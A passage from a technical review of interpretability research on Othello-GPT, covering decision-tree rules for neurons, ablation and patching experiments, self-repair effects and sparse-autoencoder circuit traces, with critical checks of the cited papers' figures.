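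The trees did consistently better than two simpler methods, lasso regression and RIPPER. Lasso regression predicts the activation as a weighted sum of the inputs, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. A weighted sum approximates an AND poorly. If C0, D1 and E2 each contribute a third of the activation, a board that meets two of the conditions gets two thirds of the full value, when it should get zero. RIPPER builds lists of AND rules for when a neuron is on. Singh and colleagues compared it with binary trees, counting a neuron as on when its activation was above a tenth of its maximum. RIPPER can express AND rules, so its lower F1 scores must have another cause, perhaps the way it searches for rules.

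A good fit could still depend on the wrong inputs, because squares on an Othello board are correlated. Singh and colleagues therefore used the neuron's weights to check the inputs that each method selected. For every square, they measured how closely the neuron's input weights aligned with the probe directions for mine, theirs, empty, flipped and just played. They kept the features whose alignment was more than two standard deviations from the average.

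The paper uses two scores for the overlap. Suppose a method selects four features, the weights select five, and three appear in both sets. Containment is 3/5, the share of the weight-based features that the method also selected. (The paper's text describes it as a share of the method's own features, but the formula divides by the weight-based set.) The Jaccard index is 3/6, the shared features divided by all distinct features in the two sets, so it also penalises extra selections. Trees scored highest on both.

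This comparison assumes that the probe directions capture how the network stores the board. To test that, Singh and colleagues removed these directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three states. At that depth, there seems to be no second linear copy of the board that a neuron could use. However, the trees and the weight comparison use the same five kinds of feature, so they could agree and still miss a feature outside that set.

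### From a pattern to its neurons

The logical descriptions can also be used to find the neurons that respond to a particular pattern. For the example query "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine", Singh and colleagues' tool inserts the three conditions into every neuron's description and returns the neurons for which the result is true.

The invented neuron above would be in the list because the query satisfies the neuron's first AND. The second AND is false, since E2 can't be both mine and theirs, but the OR needs only one AND to be true. A neuron for "C0 empty, C1 theirs, C2 mine" would not be in the list because the query doesn't specify C1 or C2. That pattern also makes C0 legal, but along the row.

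The query would also return a neuron described only as "D1 theirs AND E2 mine", even though that description doesn't require C0 to be empty and the neuron may have nothing to do with C0. The results are therefore only candidates, and they should include L5N1393, given what the inspection by hand found. To decide which candidates help predict C0, we also need to know what each neuron writes to the residual stream and how removing it changes the model's predictions.

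### Why the rules are mainly in layers 5 and 6

Neurons whose activity a decision tree predicts well are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. By then the model has nearly finished computing the board, so a neuron can read the conditions of a board pattern directly from the residual stream. The tree receives the same conditions as inputs.

Neurons in earlier layers help compute the board, and the trees' inputs are less suited to describing them. The inputs can express L1N421's rule, for example, but they don't include who owned a square three moves ago or when it last flipped. A neuron that combines evidence from older positions may therefore follow a simple rule that these trees cannot express.

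Early neurons also work from the network's provisional estimate of the board, whereas the tree receives the true board. A neuron could respond reliably to the network's estimate of D1 and still look erratic whenever that estimate is wrong. This is probably not the main reason for the poor fits, because Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the network's estimates and these did about as well. Ruling it out for the earliest layers, where the estimates are least accurate, would require a breakdown by layer.

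The evidence for rules about flips is also generally weaker. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* treats the failure of its general flipping rules as mild evidence that single neurons don't carry out interpretable rules, but other rules might still fit.

### The neurons without a good tree

Even in layer 5, 1,135 neurons fall short of the cutoff. Some may need more conditions than the trees allow. A board pattern needs one condition per square, so a path of four tests through a tree cannot fully specify a line of five squares. Of the 960 patterns that can occur, 532 have three or four squares and 428 have five or more. Lin and colleagues' 75.2% coverage amounts to at least 722 patterns, so at least 190 of the covered patterns must be too long for a single path. Since short patterns are more common in play, a tree may still fit a neuron well overall while leaving out its rarer,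 longer patterns.

Other neurons may respond to continuous quantities. The clearest case is a clock neuron, whose activation rises steadily during the game, because the tree doesn't have the move number as an input. The tree could estimate the move number from whether a few outer squares are occupied, but four yes/no tests can't count 40 discs, so it would approximate the steady rise with a few rough steps.

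The remaining possibility is that the meaningful unit is a group of neurons. Several neurons could each respond to a mixture of patterns, and their outputs could add up to a clear signal for one square. The group could then follow a simple rule even if no single neuron appears to. Singh and colleagues suggest fitting trees to groups of neurons, but they do not estimate how many of the poorly fitted neurons belong to any of these categories.

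### When the inputs are the limit

Zhang tested more directly whether the tree or its inputs limited the fit. He fitted trees of up to ten levels to the dictionary features of the 6×6 network, using about 700 yes/no inputs that included the six previous moves, the phase of the game and the number of legal moves. He then repeated the fit with random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. If only the forest predicts a feature well, the inputs are adequate but the rule is too complicated for one tree. If neither does, the inputs probably lack something the feature depends on.

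Zhang made this comparison for dictionaries that rebuild each MLP's output from its input and for dictionaries that rebuild the residual stream. The table gives the share of features for which each method reached an F1 above 0.9. It leaves out the few features for which only the single tree succeeded.

| Result | MLP dictionary (%) | Residual stream dictionary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the single tree and the forest | 70.9 | 70.3 |
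| Only the forest | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| Neither | 13.1 | 20.0 |

More than one feature in eight had no good description even with a much larger set of inputs. Zhang concludes that better inputs would help more than better classifiers. That is reasonable, but the failure of both methods doesn't prove that a suitable input exists, because some features may have no short description in terms of the game.

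Zhang also argues that Singh and colleagues' trees could not get beyond an R² of about 0.8 because single neurons mix several meanings, whereas many of his dictionary features reach an F1 above 0.99. The comparison doesn't establish that cause, because R² and F1 measure different things and Zhang used deeper trees with more inputs on a different network. In the last layer of that network, only 1.8% of the MLP dictionary's features reached an F1 above 0.99.

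### A match is not a function

A neuron that matches a rule may not have the function the rule suggests. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how exclusively they were active when the latest move had flipped G2. Of the top four, two mark G2 as "theirs" in the residual stream, as expected, but the other two have different functions related to G2.

Lin and colleagues found that almost all pattern neurons in layer 7 have output weights that strongly lower the score of the legal move they detect, although one would expect them to raise it.

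A good match also doesn't show that the network relies on the neuron. Several neurons may detect the same pattern, so removing one may hardly change the prediction. A neuron in layer 6 may also respond to the raised score for C0 that L5N1393 has already written, rather than to the three squares directly. Both neurons would have the same rule in the survey. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to change L5N1393's activity and measure the effect on the layer 6 neuron.

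## Removing and replacing neurons

One early experiment did change the activity of L5N1393. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that ended in G0 instead of H0. C0 was a legal next move only in the original. He then copied the activation of one neuron at a time from one version into the other and measured the effect on C0's score.

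Copying a neuron's activation from the altered version into the original tests whether the neuron is necessary for the network to treat C0 as legal. None of the neurons Nanda tested was necessary, although those in layer 7 had a small effect. Copying in the other direction tests whether a neuron is sufficient. L5N1393, which detects that C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, restored 75% of the difference in C0's score on its own. The two results are compatible if other neurons detect the same pattern and still activate when L5N1393 does not. Both results come from a single position, and Nanda tested only the neurons whose activations differed most between the versions.

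L5N1393 can't have done all this through its own output weights, because their direct effect on C0's score was much smaller. Some layer 6 neurons also changed, so they respond at least partly to L5N1393's output and not only to the squares.

In each unpatched version, one layer 7 neuron strongly lowered C0's score. It was apparently a different neuron each time, since the two largest changes between the versions (+2.43 and −2.47) almost cancelled. Patching in L5N1393 made both effects much weaker. Nanda guessed that this had to do with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training and so favours networks with backups. A simpler explanation may be that neither layer 7 neuron got its usual input, because the patched network received a signal for C0 from one neuron and signals against it from others, a mixture that no real game would produce.

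### Removing single pattern neurons

The researchers who found the 610 board pattern neurons also ablated them one at a time. For each neuron, they collected games containing at least one of its patterns and compared the probability of the move those patterns make legal before and after ablating the neuron. In layers 3 to 6, the probability fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. Each of the other squares gained 0.03 points, which is about an equal split of the lost 1.5 points.

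This is a small effect. If eight moves are legal, each should have a probability of 12.5%, and removing the neuron would lower one move's probability to 11%. The drop is consistent with these neurons promoting the moves they detect, but the network hardly depends on any single neuron.

Ablating a pattern neuron in layer 7 had the opposite effect and a much larger one. It raised the probability of the move the neuron detects by an average of 15 percentage points, which would take one of eight equally likely moves from 12.5% to 27.5%. The ablations confirm what the output weights had suggested, that these neurons lower the score of the move they detect.

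The researchers hypothesize that layer 7 evens out the scores of the legal moves, as the uniform target requires. In the earlier example, C5 was legal through two patterns and B5 through one. If the earlier layers add 3 to a square's score for every pattern, C5 becomes about 20 times as likely as B5 (e³ ≈ 20). A neuron in layer 7 could correct this by subtracting 3 from C5's score.

For this to work, the neuron for C5 has to be more active when C5 has two patterns than when it has one. If each square's neuron subtracted the same amount whenever the move was legal, the gap between C5 and B5 would stay the same. High F1 scores show only that the neurons are active when some pattern is present, so this part of the hypothesis is untested.

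The rise of 15 points doesn't show what the negative contribution is for either, because removing any large negative contribution makes a move too likely when the legal moves are finely balanced. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLP layers also lower the score of the most likely token in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Predicting ordinary text doesn't require a uniform output, so the effect in that model must have another explanation. Its training didn't use dropout, so Nanda's guess doesn't apply there either.

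Comparing 1.5 points with 15 also exaggerates the difference between the layers. When a neuron in layer 5 is removed, later components can make up for some of the loss. Only the final normalisation and the output map come after layer 7, so removing one of its neurons affects the scores directly.

### Replacing neurons with decision trees

Removing a neuron can show that the network needs it, but not what the network uses it for. Singh and colleagues also replaced neurons with their decision trees, to test whether each tree captures the part of the neuron's activity that matters. They replaced every neuron with an R² above 0.7 in several layers at once, starting from either the first layer or the last. They left out layer 7, which they think mostly cleans up the final output and which simple rules explain poorly.

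They measured how often the network still predicted legal moves and how much its whole output changed. For the second measure they used the KL divergence,

Σₘ p(m) log( p(m) / q(m) )

where p is one of the two output distributions, before or after the change, and q is the other. It is zero when the two are identical. With the trees in place, accuracy stayed high and the divergence stayed low. When Singh and colleagues instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

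The comparison with average activations is more informative because a neuron fixed at its average still adds its usual amount to the stream but no longer responds to the board. The drop in performance must therefore come largely from the lost information about the position. The trees evidently supply enough of that information, even though they may miss up to 30% of the variation in each neuron's activity.

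The trees receive the true board as input, which the network is still working out in the early layers. A tree in layer 1 that tests whether D4 is theirs may therefore insert a correct answer that the original neuron didn't have. Accuracy could then stay high because the trees help the network rather than imitate it. This makes little difference in layers 5 and 6, where the network's own board is more than 99% correct. The test also provides no evidence about neurons without a good tree, which are the majority even in layer 5.

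### Removing the neurons for one pattern

A neuron could have a good tree and still not do the specific job that the tree suggests. To test this, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. Both patterns make the square legal and lie equally far from the centre. They randomly assigned one pattern as the target and the other as the control.

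They then used the trees to find the neurons that respond to the target pattern and set all of them to zero. They did this in positions from 500 games that contained either the target or the control, but not both. If the trees are right, the move should lose much more probability where the target makes it legal than in the control positions. The table gives the results for all 60 squares and for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block.

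| Effect on the legal move | Target, 60 squares | Control, 60 squares | Ratio | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score (logits) | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Average fall in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Below 10% of original probability (% of cases) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 34.4 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
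| Below 5% of original probability (% of cases) | 19.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 23.9 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Below 1% of original probability (% of cases) | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 0.76 | 10.1 |

Every measure shows a larger effect for the target, so the trees find neurons with some specific influence on the right pattern. Over all squares, the effect is about 2 to 4 times as strong as for the controls. Singh and colleagues give a figure of about 5 to 10 times in their abstract, but only two of the ten ratios are in that range, and both come from the strictest thresholds applied to the 48 outer squares. They tried this smaller set after finding weak results for the 12 squares next to the centre, where they suspect that different patterns share more neurons.

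The two sets of averages are also inconsistent if every square has equal weight. The 48 outer squares alone would bring the average over 60 squares to at least 6.2% in the last row, but the table has 5.8%. Perhaps squares with more positions have more weight, or the random choice of targets differed between the two analyses. The mismatch doesn't change the direction of the result, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact ratios.

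The controls are affected too, by 0.723 logits on average. A neuron often responds to several patterns for the same square, so removing the neurons for one pattern can weaken another. Some neurons' descriptions may also be too general, such as one that requires only two of the three conditions.

Removing the target neurons lowered accuracy over all 60 squares only slightly, from 99.996% to 99.4%. By the usual standard, a prediction is correct if the K highest-scoring moves are all legal, where K is the number of legal moves. The ablation therefore causes an error only if it pushes a legal move's score below an illegal move's, and the gap between them is normally very large.

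In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, D1's score fell from 8.56 to 4.05, while illegal moves scored about 2.19. If D1 had started as one of eight equally likely moves, its probability would have dropped to about 1.3% of its original value, but the prediction would still count as correct because D1 scored higher than the illegal moves. In another example, the score fell to 1.61, below some illegal moves, so the prediction counted as an error.

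The high accuracy therefore understates the damage, but the damage is incomplete. In 71% of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves. For example, the square may also be legal along a third line, because the selection of positions excludes only the control pattern. The network should then keep predicting it. Other neurons may also detect the same pattern without having a tree good enough for the search to find them.

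### A test of flipping rules

These experiments concern the step from the board to the legal moves. The main ablation test of how neurons flip discs started from L1N1411, the neuron behind the flip of D3. This neuron seems to detect captures along the diagonal from F5, G6 or H7 up to C2.

The researcher who traced this case then looked for similar neurons all over the board. He defined a flipping rule by the disc at the far end of the line, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. A rule is true when exactly that number of my discs lies between the new disc and an end disc that is theirs. Capturing E4 and D3 from F5 is one rule, and capturing F5, E4 and D3 from G6 is another, so L1N1411 should match several. The rules cover the same lines as the board patterns, but just after the move instead of before it, so at most 960 rules can apply.

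To match neurons with rules, he compared each neuron's average activation when a rule was true with its average when the rule was false, over 10,000 games. A difference above 0.17 counted as a match. He chose this value because the neurons' activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron that passes must have a positive average when the rule is true.

A neuron can match a rule without being a good detector of it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 in 15% of the positions where a rule is true and in 5% of the others, and zero otherwise. The difference in average activation is 0.2, so the neuron counts as a match even though it misses the rule 85% of the time. Rules about capturing many discs are true mostly late in the game, so a neuron that becomes more active with the move number could match them. Most rules matched no neurons or only a handful, but some matched a great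 many, particularly in later layers.

For each move in the main test, the researcher worked out which rules were true, left the neurons assigned to them unchanged, and set all the others to their averages. He then checked whether this reduced network gave the same result on the squares where the full network changes its reading between "flipped" and "not flipped" in that layer. As a baseline, he set all the neurons to their averages.

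The selected neurons did no better than this baseline, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched the rules that much of the MLP remained intact. The set-up did work for the D3 example with L1N1411. There are several possible explanations for the general failure:

- **Wrong rules.** A list of exact captures poorly describes a neuron like L1N421, which doesn't check who owns the discs. The test also includes squares where a layer withdraws a mistaken flip, and none of the rules covers that.
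- **Loose matching.** The low threshold probably assigned many irrelevant neurons to rules. This can't easily explain the failure in early layers, though. The extra neurons keep their real activations, which should usually bring the result closer to that of the full network.
- **Distributed computation.** Many neurons may each contribute a little to a flip without matching any rule. Removing all of them would then do more damage than the few remaining neurons can make up for.
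- **A programming error.** The researcher allows for this, since he had checked only the one example thoroughly.

The first and third explanations seem the most likely, and both can be true. The selection must leave out most of the important neurons in the early layers, either because they follow other rules or because their individual effects are small. Even the researcher's cautious reading, that this is mild evidence against interpretable rules in single neurons, may be too strong, since L1N421 wouldn't fit his rules exactly either. Singh and colleagues go further and cite the work as having identified flip circuits that are not based on rules, but the test rejected only one set of rules.

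### Bypassing layers 1 to 6

The late-layer substitution mentioned earlier comes from the same investigation. In it, the last MLP receives only the output of layer 0 and the output of layer 7's heads. The direct outputs of layers 1 to 6 are apparently missing from the final sum as well. Illegal top choices rose from 0.007% to 0.061%, or from 4 errors to about 37 over 1,024 games. An F1 score for the predicted moves also fell from 0.993 to 0.961, so the substitution does some harm beyond the extra illegal top choices.

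Layers 1 to 6 still contribute as usual in this experiment, because layer 7's heads read the complete stream. The researcher also tried fixing some of these layers at their averages, either late layers early in the game or early layers late in the game, but performance was not maintained as well.

The model's top choice is nearly always legal even when the direct output of all the pattern neurons in layers 5 and 6 is missing. This complicates the simple account in which the early layers compute the board, layers 5 and 6 write the legal moves into the stream, and the output map reads them from there. Layer 7's heads may copy the neurons' signals from the current position, so that the information about legal moves reaches the output through attention. Alternatively, the heads may pass on the board, and the last MLP may work out the legal moves by itself.

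An experiment by Hazineh and colleagues favours the first possibility. They took two possible moves from the same position and changed the network's activations after one move to represent the board after the other. Changes made in the last two layers seemed to have no effect on the predicted next move. If layer 7's heads mainly carried board information for the last MLP to process, editing the board just before layer 7 should still have changed the prediction.

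Even then, no single layer would separate the two stages. Nanda found that he sometimes had to edit the board before layer 4 for the predictions to change, and that sometimes the network hadn't finished computing the board before layer 5. Some squares may be ready for use while the network is still computing others.

### How ablation can mislead

Redundancy is the most obvious problem. In Nanda's experiment, L5N1393 seemed unnecessary in one direction but sufficient for most of the effect in the other, so removing it alone would have suggested that it didn't matter. Removing a group of neurons partly avoids this. In Singh and colleagues' test, this lowered the target move's probability by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 1.5 when researchers removed single neurons in layers 3 to 6, although the positions were different. But any backup that the search doesn't find stays in place. Nanda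 suggests retraining the network without dropout, which should make it less redundant.

Other components can also change their behaviour after an ablation. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer from their language model, a later attention layer contributed more to the prediction, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the likely token's score lowered it less. The total effect of removing a layer was therefore often smaller than the layer's direct contribution. Layer 7 of Othello-GPT could hide the effect of earlier neurons in the same way. If removing L5N1393 lowers C0's score and layer 7 then subtracts less from it, the final probability barely changes.

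Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of compensation comes from components that constantly oppose a signal. When an ablation weakens the signal, their opposition shrinks in proportion. On this account, compensation isn't a special response to damage. They changed the main signal in steps in four language models as the models judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed the signal. If layer 7 works like this, evening out the legal moves and compensating for lost neurons would be the same behaviour. But Nanda's patching result doesn't quite fit, because the negative neurons in layer 7 became weaker when C0 gained support.

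Part of the compensation can come from normalisation alone. The network divides the final stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, this factor drops to S′ and all the scores grow. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in a token's score after the removal of a head in the last layer as

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

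where Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the score is 10 and the head loses a contribution of 0.3. If S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by only about 0.11. If it is 1.05, the score rises by about 0.19, even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda did find cases in which setting a helpful head to zero raised the score. In Othello-GPT, the other legal moves would get the same boost, so this distorts raw scores more than it distorts the balance between moves.

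An ablation can produce activations that never occur in a real game. To show this, Ahmad and colleagues put different ablations on one scale, where +1 is the neuron's normal activation and −1 is its activation on a matched input with the opposite property. Values outside this range are unnatural. If a pattern neuron has an activation of 2 when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, setting it to zero gives −1, the normal value for an absent pattern. If the two activations are instead 3 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives −5, which is far outside the range later layers normally receive.

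Setting a single neuron to its average activation avoids such extremes, but the averages of many neurons can be unnatural in combination. If a neuron's activation is 2 in a tenth of positions and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.2, a faint signal that its pattern is present. The flipping test fixed most of the 2,048 neurons in a layer at such averages, which together gave weak evidence for hundreds of patterns that could never occur on the same board.

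## Circuits traced through dictionary features

Ablating neurons produces unnatural activations, and neurons may not be the units in which the network represents the board. He et al. tried to avoid both problems by splitting the activations of their smaller Othello network into dictionary features and calculating how much each feature contributes to later ones, without changing any activations.

### Why single neurons may be the wrong unit

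According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. This is possible if the directions for different properties are only roughly at right angles. Each active property then slightly disturbs the readings of the others, but the disturbance stays small if few properties are active at once.

He and colleagues' network has only 128 dimensions and 512 neurons per MLP. Each of the 60 playable squares needs two independent directions, one for whether it is occupied and one for who owns the disc. The four centre squares are never empty, so they need only the ownership direction. That makes 124 directions for the board alone. If they were all at right angles, only four dimensions would be left for the latest move, the flips and the legal moves.

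Superposition can also affect neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, and one pattern may be spread over many neurons. This could explain some of the neurons for which the surveys found no good rule. Attention heads in language models have the same problem. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, have several unrelated roles.

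### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the separate network that learns dictionary features. For an activation vector x, it first calculates the strength of each feature i and then adds up the features' directions:

wᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction that the feature reads, dᵢ is the direction that it writes, and the b terms are constants. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features can be completely inactive. Training adjusts the directions and constants to minimise

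|x − x̂|² + α Σᵢ wᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises active features. A larger α gives fewer active features but usually larger errors.

Researchers hope that the shortest description of an activation lists the properties the network represents. Training the dictionary doesn't guarantee this, because it favors short descriptions whether or not they match those properties. For example, if several squares often have a particular combination of owners, one feature for the whole combination may give a shorter description than a feature for each square.

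The SAE's features also come without labels. To interpret one, He and colleagues collected the 2,048 board states, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most strongly. They plotted which moves players had just made in those states, which squares were occupied and by whom, which discs had flipped and which moves were legal.

### Where to place the dictionaries

A dictionary for the residual stream would show what the network has computed by a given layer. But activations change with depth, so one dictionary for all layers would fit poorly. If each layer had its own dictionary, the features before and after a layer would belong to different sets, and subtracting one from the other wouldn't show what the layer had added.

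He and colleagues also decided against training dictionaries on the 512 neurons inside each MLP. If a dictionary grows in proportion to its input, one trained on the neurons would need 16 times as many weights as one trained on the MLP's 128-dimensional output. The MLP also compresses its 512 neuron activations into 128 numbers, so at least 384 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the residual stream. A dictionary might find features along these directions that no later component could use.

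They therefore trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs and the input encoding, so every later component receives a sum of features whose origin is known. L2A474 is feature 474 in the dictionary for layer 2's attention output, and L1M379 is feature 379 in the dictionary for layer 1's MLP output.

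### Tracing a feature backwards

**Through the OV circuit.** Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is linear in what it reads. Suppose feature k has strength wₖ at position j, and a head at position t reads that position with weight aₜⱼ. If e is the direction that a feature in the attention dictionary reads, feature k contributes

aₜⱼ wₖ (e·W_O W_V dₖ)

to that feature's input. Adding up these contributions over all heads, positions and earlier features gives the whole input, apart from constants and the dictionaries' errors. LayerNorm complicates this because it divides by a number that depends on the whole stream. He and colleagues treat that number as a constant, equal to its value in the position under study.

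**Through the QK circuit.** An attention score depends on two positions, so the credit goes to pairs of features. If the current position contains features k with strengths wₖ and the earlier one contains features l with strengths vₗ, the score is approximately

Σₖ Σₗ wₖ vₗ (W_Q dₖ)·(W_K dₗ)

Each term is the amount by which one pair raises or lowers the score. By the last layer, about 1,000 features are active in each position's stream, so there can be about a million pairs.

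These terms explain one score but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. If a pair of features adds 3 to every position's score, it looks important in the breakdown but changes none of the weights. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not explain the softmax. Breaking down the difference between two positions' scores would at least remove contributions common to both.

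**Through an MLP.** An MLP is harder because a neuron's response isn't proportional to its input. Its activation function can be written as z × g(z), where z is the input and g is a gate. For ReLU the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 when it is negative. For the smoother GELU it rises gradually from 0 to 1. He and colleagues calculate the gate from the full input and then hold it fixed, which makes the rest linear. An earlier feature k then contributes

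Σₙ gₙ (inₙ·wₖdₖ) (e·outₙ)

to a feature in the MLP's dictionary, where inₙ and outₙ are neuron n's input and output weights and gₙ is its gate. They call this the approximate direct contribution.

For example, a ReLU neuron might receive 3 from feature A, 2 from feature B and −4 from a constant. Its total input is 1, which is positive, so its gate is 1. Each unit of its activation adds 2 to the input of a later feature.

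| Source | Adds to the neuron's input | Contribution with the gate fixed | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| Feature B | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Constant | −4 | −8 | not tested |
| Total | 1 | 2 | |

The neuron works as an AND, since removing either feature makes its input negative and silences it. The contributions correctly identify both features but rank A above B, even though the neuron needs both. They also add up to far more than the neuron's actual effect, and the constant makes up the difference.

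He and colleagues compared this method with patching in 180 MLP features, the three most active in each of the six layers for ten inputs. For each feature, they used the method to list the five earlier features with the largest contributions, then made a second list by patching, removing one earlier feature at a time and rerunning only the MLP. The average overlap was 0.68, counting shared features as a fraction of all distinct features in the two lists. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 0.67, so the methods usually agree on most of the important inputs. The test doesn't show whether those inputs affect the network's move, because the patching stopped at the MLP.

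The approximation misses more when a feature works by keeping a neuron silent. Suppose a later feature has the strength 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a − 2b), where a and b are each 0 or 1. This is an OR, because the result is 1 if either input is 1. Whenever the OR is true, the neuron's gate is closed, so the method assigns no credit to either input and attributes the result to the constant.

Patching one feature at a time also fails when both inputs are active, because removing only one doesn't change the result. If only a is active, patching detects its effect, but holding the gate fixed still hides it. He et al. suspect that a neuron of this kind explains a failed trace of L4M319, in which the largest contributors appeared to be constants from two dictionaries.

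This could be a serious gap for Othello, where inhibition seems common. In the original network, for example, an earlier move at B4 silences L0N377, which would otherwise block L1N421. With a fixed gate, the move would get almost no credit for this effect.

### Features from layer to layer

He and colleagues found four main kinds of feature. The table swaps their labels "mine" and "theirs", as before.

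| Dictionaries | Common features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, attention and MLP | Latest move | L0A53: G3 is the latest move; L0M996: A4 has just captured B4 |
| Layer 1 attention to layer 4 MLP | Owners of discs | L1A626: F1 is mine; L1M158: E2 is theirs |
| Layer 5 attention | Empty squares | L5A336: C3 is empty |
| Layer 5 MLP | Legal moves | L5M733: B3 is legal |

The order is similar to that in the original network, with the board in the middle layers and legal moves at the end. The stages overlap, since latest-move features also appear in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3. Some layer 0 features already combine a move with the disc it captures, which fits the finding that flips can be read early in the original network.

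It is surprising to find empty squares this late, because the original network has almost finished computing which squares are occupied by the end of layer 0's attention heads. Like the last layer's heads in the original, the heads in layer 5 may be gathering the information the last MLP uses to mark legal moves, but none of the three circuits that He and colleagues traced covers this step.

### Attention merges three boards

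The first trace follows L2A474, the most active feature in layer 2's attention output on a randomly chosen input. White had just captured C3 by playing B4 on the eighth move, so Black was next to move. The feature describes six squares. Its three largest contributors come from three different positions and together cover all six.

| Source | Squares there | Main head in layer 2 | Squares after move 8 |
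|---|---|---|---|
| L1M179 at move 6 | D2 is theirs | Head 5 | D2 is theirs |
| L1M755 at move 7 | C2, D3 and E4 are theirs | Head 2 | C2, D3 and E4 are mine |
| L1M379 at move 8 | C3 and D4 are theirs | Head 5 | C3 and D4 are theirs |

Head 5 reads White's positions and keeps the label, while head 2 reads Black's position and reverses the label, as expected of theirs and mine heads. In each case, the main head supplies between 105% and 113% of the contribution, so the combined contribution of the other heads is slightly negative. At least for these contributors, the two heads therefore divide the work cleanly.

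The trace is also a concrete example of the "previous color circuit" proposed in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, although in a different network. Layer 1's MLP detects the capture of C3 at move 8, and layer 2 then combines that result with partial boards from moves 6 and 7.

He et al. suggest that this mechanism could also produce illegal moves. A head may copy an outdated owner for a square from an earlier position. Later boards or flip signals usually outweigh it, but when they don't, the wrong owner remains. He et al. did not trace an illegal move and left the question for future work.

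The three contributors account for only a small part of L2A474's activation. He and colleagues report that most of the other contributors have the same or a similar meaning, and they attribute this to redundancy. They trained their network without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of redundancy in Othello networks. But the repeated meanings may also come from the dictionaries, which can split one signal in the network into several similar features.

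### How a head finds the other player's moves

The second trace concerns head 0 in layer 1, which reads the moves of the player about to move. He and colleagues call it an "attending to theirs" head, but it is a mine head in this report's terms. They split its attention score from token 14, a black move in this example, to token 13, a white move.

The largest contributions came from pairs that mark the two moves as belonging to different players. At token 14, the position encoding and L0A195 indicate a black move. At token 13, the position encoding, L0M847 and L0A659 indicate a white one.

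A simple invented rule shows how this can produce alternating attention. Let s be +1 for a black move and −1 for a white one, and let the score for reading position j from position t be

−2 sₜ sⱼ

A pair of moves by different players then scores 2, and a pair by the same player scores −2. After the softmax, each move by the other player gets e⁴ (about 55) times the attention weight of each move by the current player. The head uses the same learned weights for Black and White.

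He et al. describe this as a fairly universal pattern for the head, although they show the feature pairs for only one score. The rule doesn't explain why recent moves often get more weight than older ones. The features they interpret as colour may just distinguish odd from even positions, since colour and parity coincide until a player passes.

### Three moves combine into a flip

In the first circuit, L1M379 already marks C3 as theirs after White captures it. For their third trace, He and colleagues asked how layer 1's MLP knows this. The three largest contributors are features in layer 0's attention output, one for each of the last three moves:

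- White played D2 at move 6.
- Black played C3 at move 7.
- White played B4 at move 8.

The three squares lie on a diagonal, with a black disc between two white ones. The attention heads supply the moves and their colours, and according to He and colleagues, the MLP combines them with a logical AND. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the circuit the same way in its comments on the paper.

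Some of the square names may be wrong. The figure caption for the third circuit gives B3, C2 and D1, one column to the left of those in the first circuit. The accompanying text says that C3 flipped, so the shift appears to be a numbering mistake. Anthropic names B4, C2 and D2, which don't lie on one line.

The evidence that L1M379 computes an AND is incomplete. The three features could also make large contributions to a neuron that adds them up and activates with only two. One test would be to remove each feature in turn, or find similar positions in which one of the moves is missing, and check whether L1M379 still activates.

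It is also unclear how the heads mark the colours. He and colleagues see strong evidence that specific heads add the colour, because head 7 contributes to all three layer 0 features while head 6 contributes to only one, L0A629. But head 7 is evidently reading moves by both players here, so knowing that information came through head 7 isn't enough to tell whose move it was. The position encoding could supply the missing information.

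The flip in this example is unusually easy to detect because all three discs were placed in the last three moves. None has had time to be flipped repeatedly, so who placed a disc is a good guide to who owns it, and layer 1 can recognise the capture from moves alone. The same method would often fail if D2 had been on the board for 20 moves. L1N421 in the original network uses a different shortcut that doesn't depend on who played the neighbouring squares, so early MLPs may estimate flips in more than one way.

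### How far the three traces can be trusted

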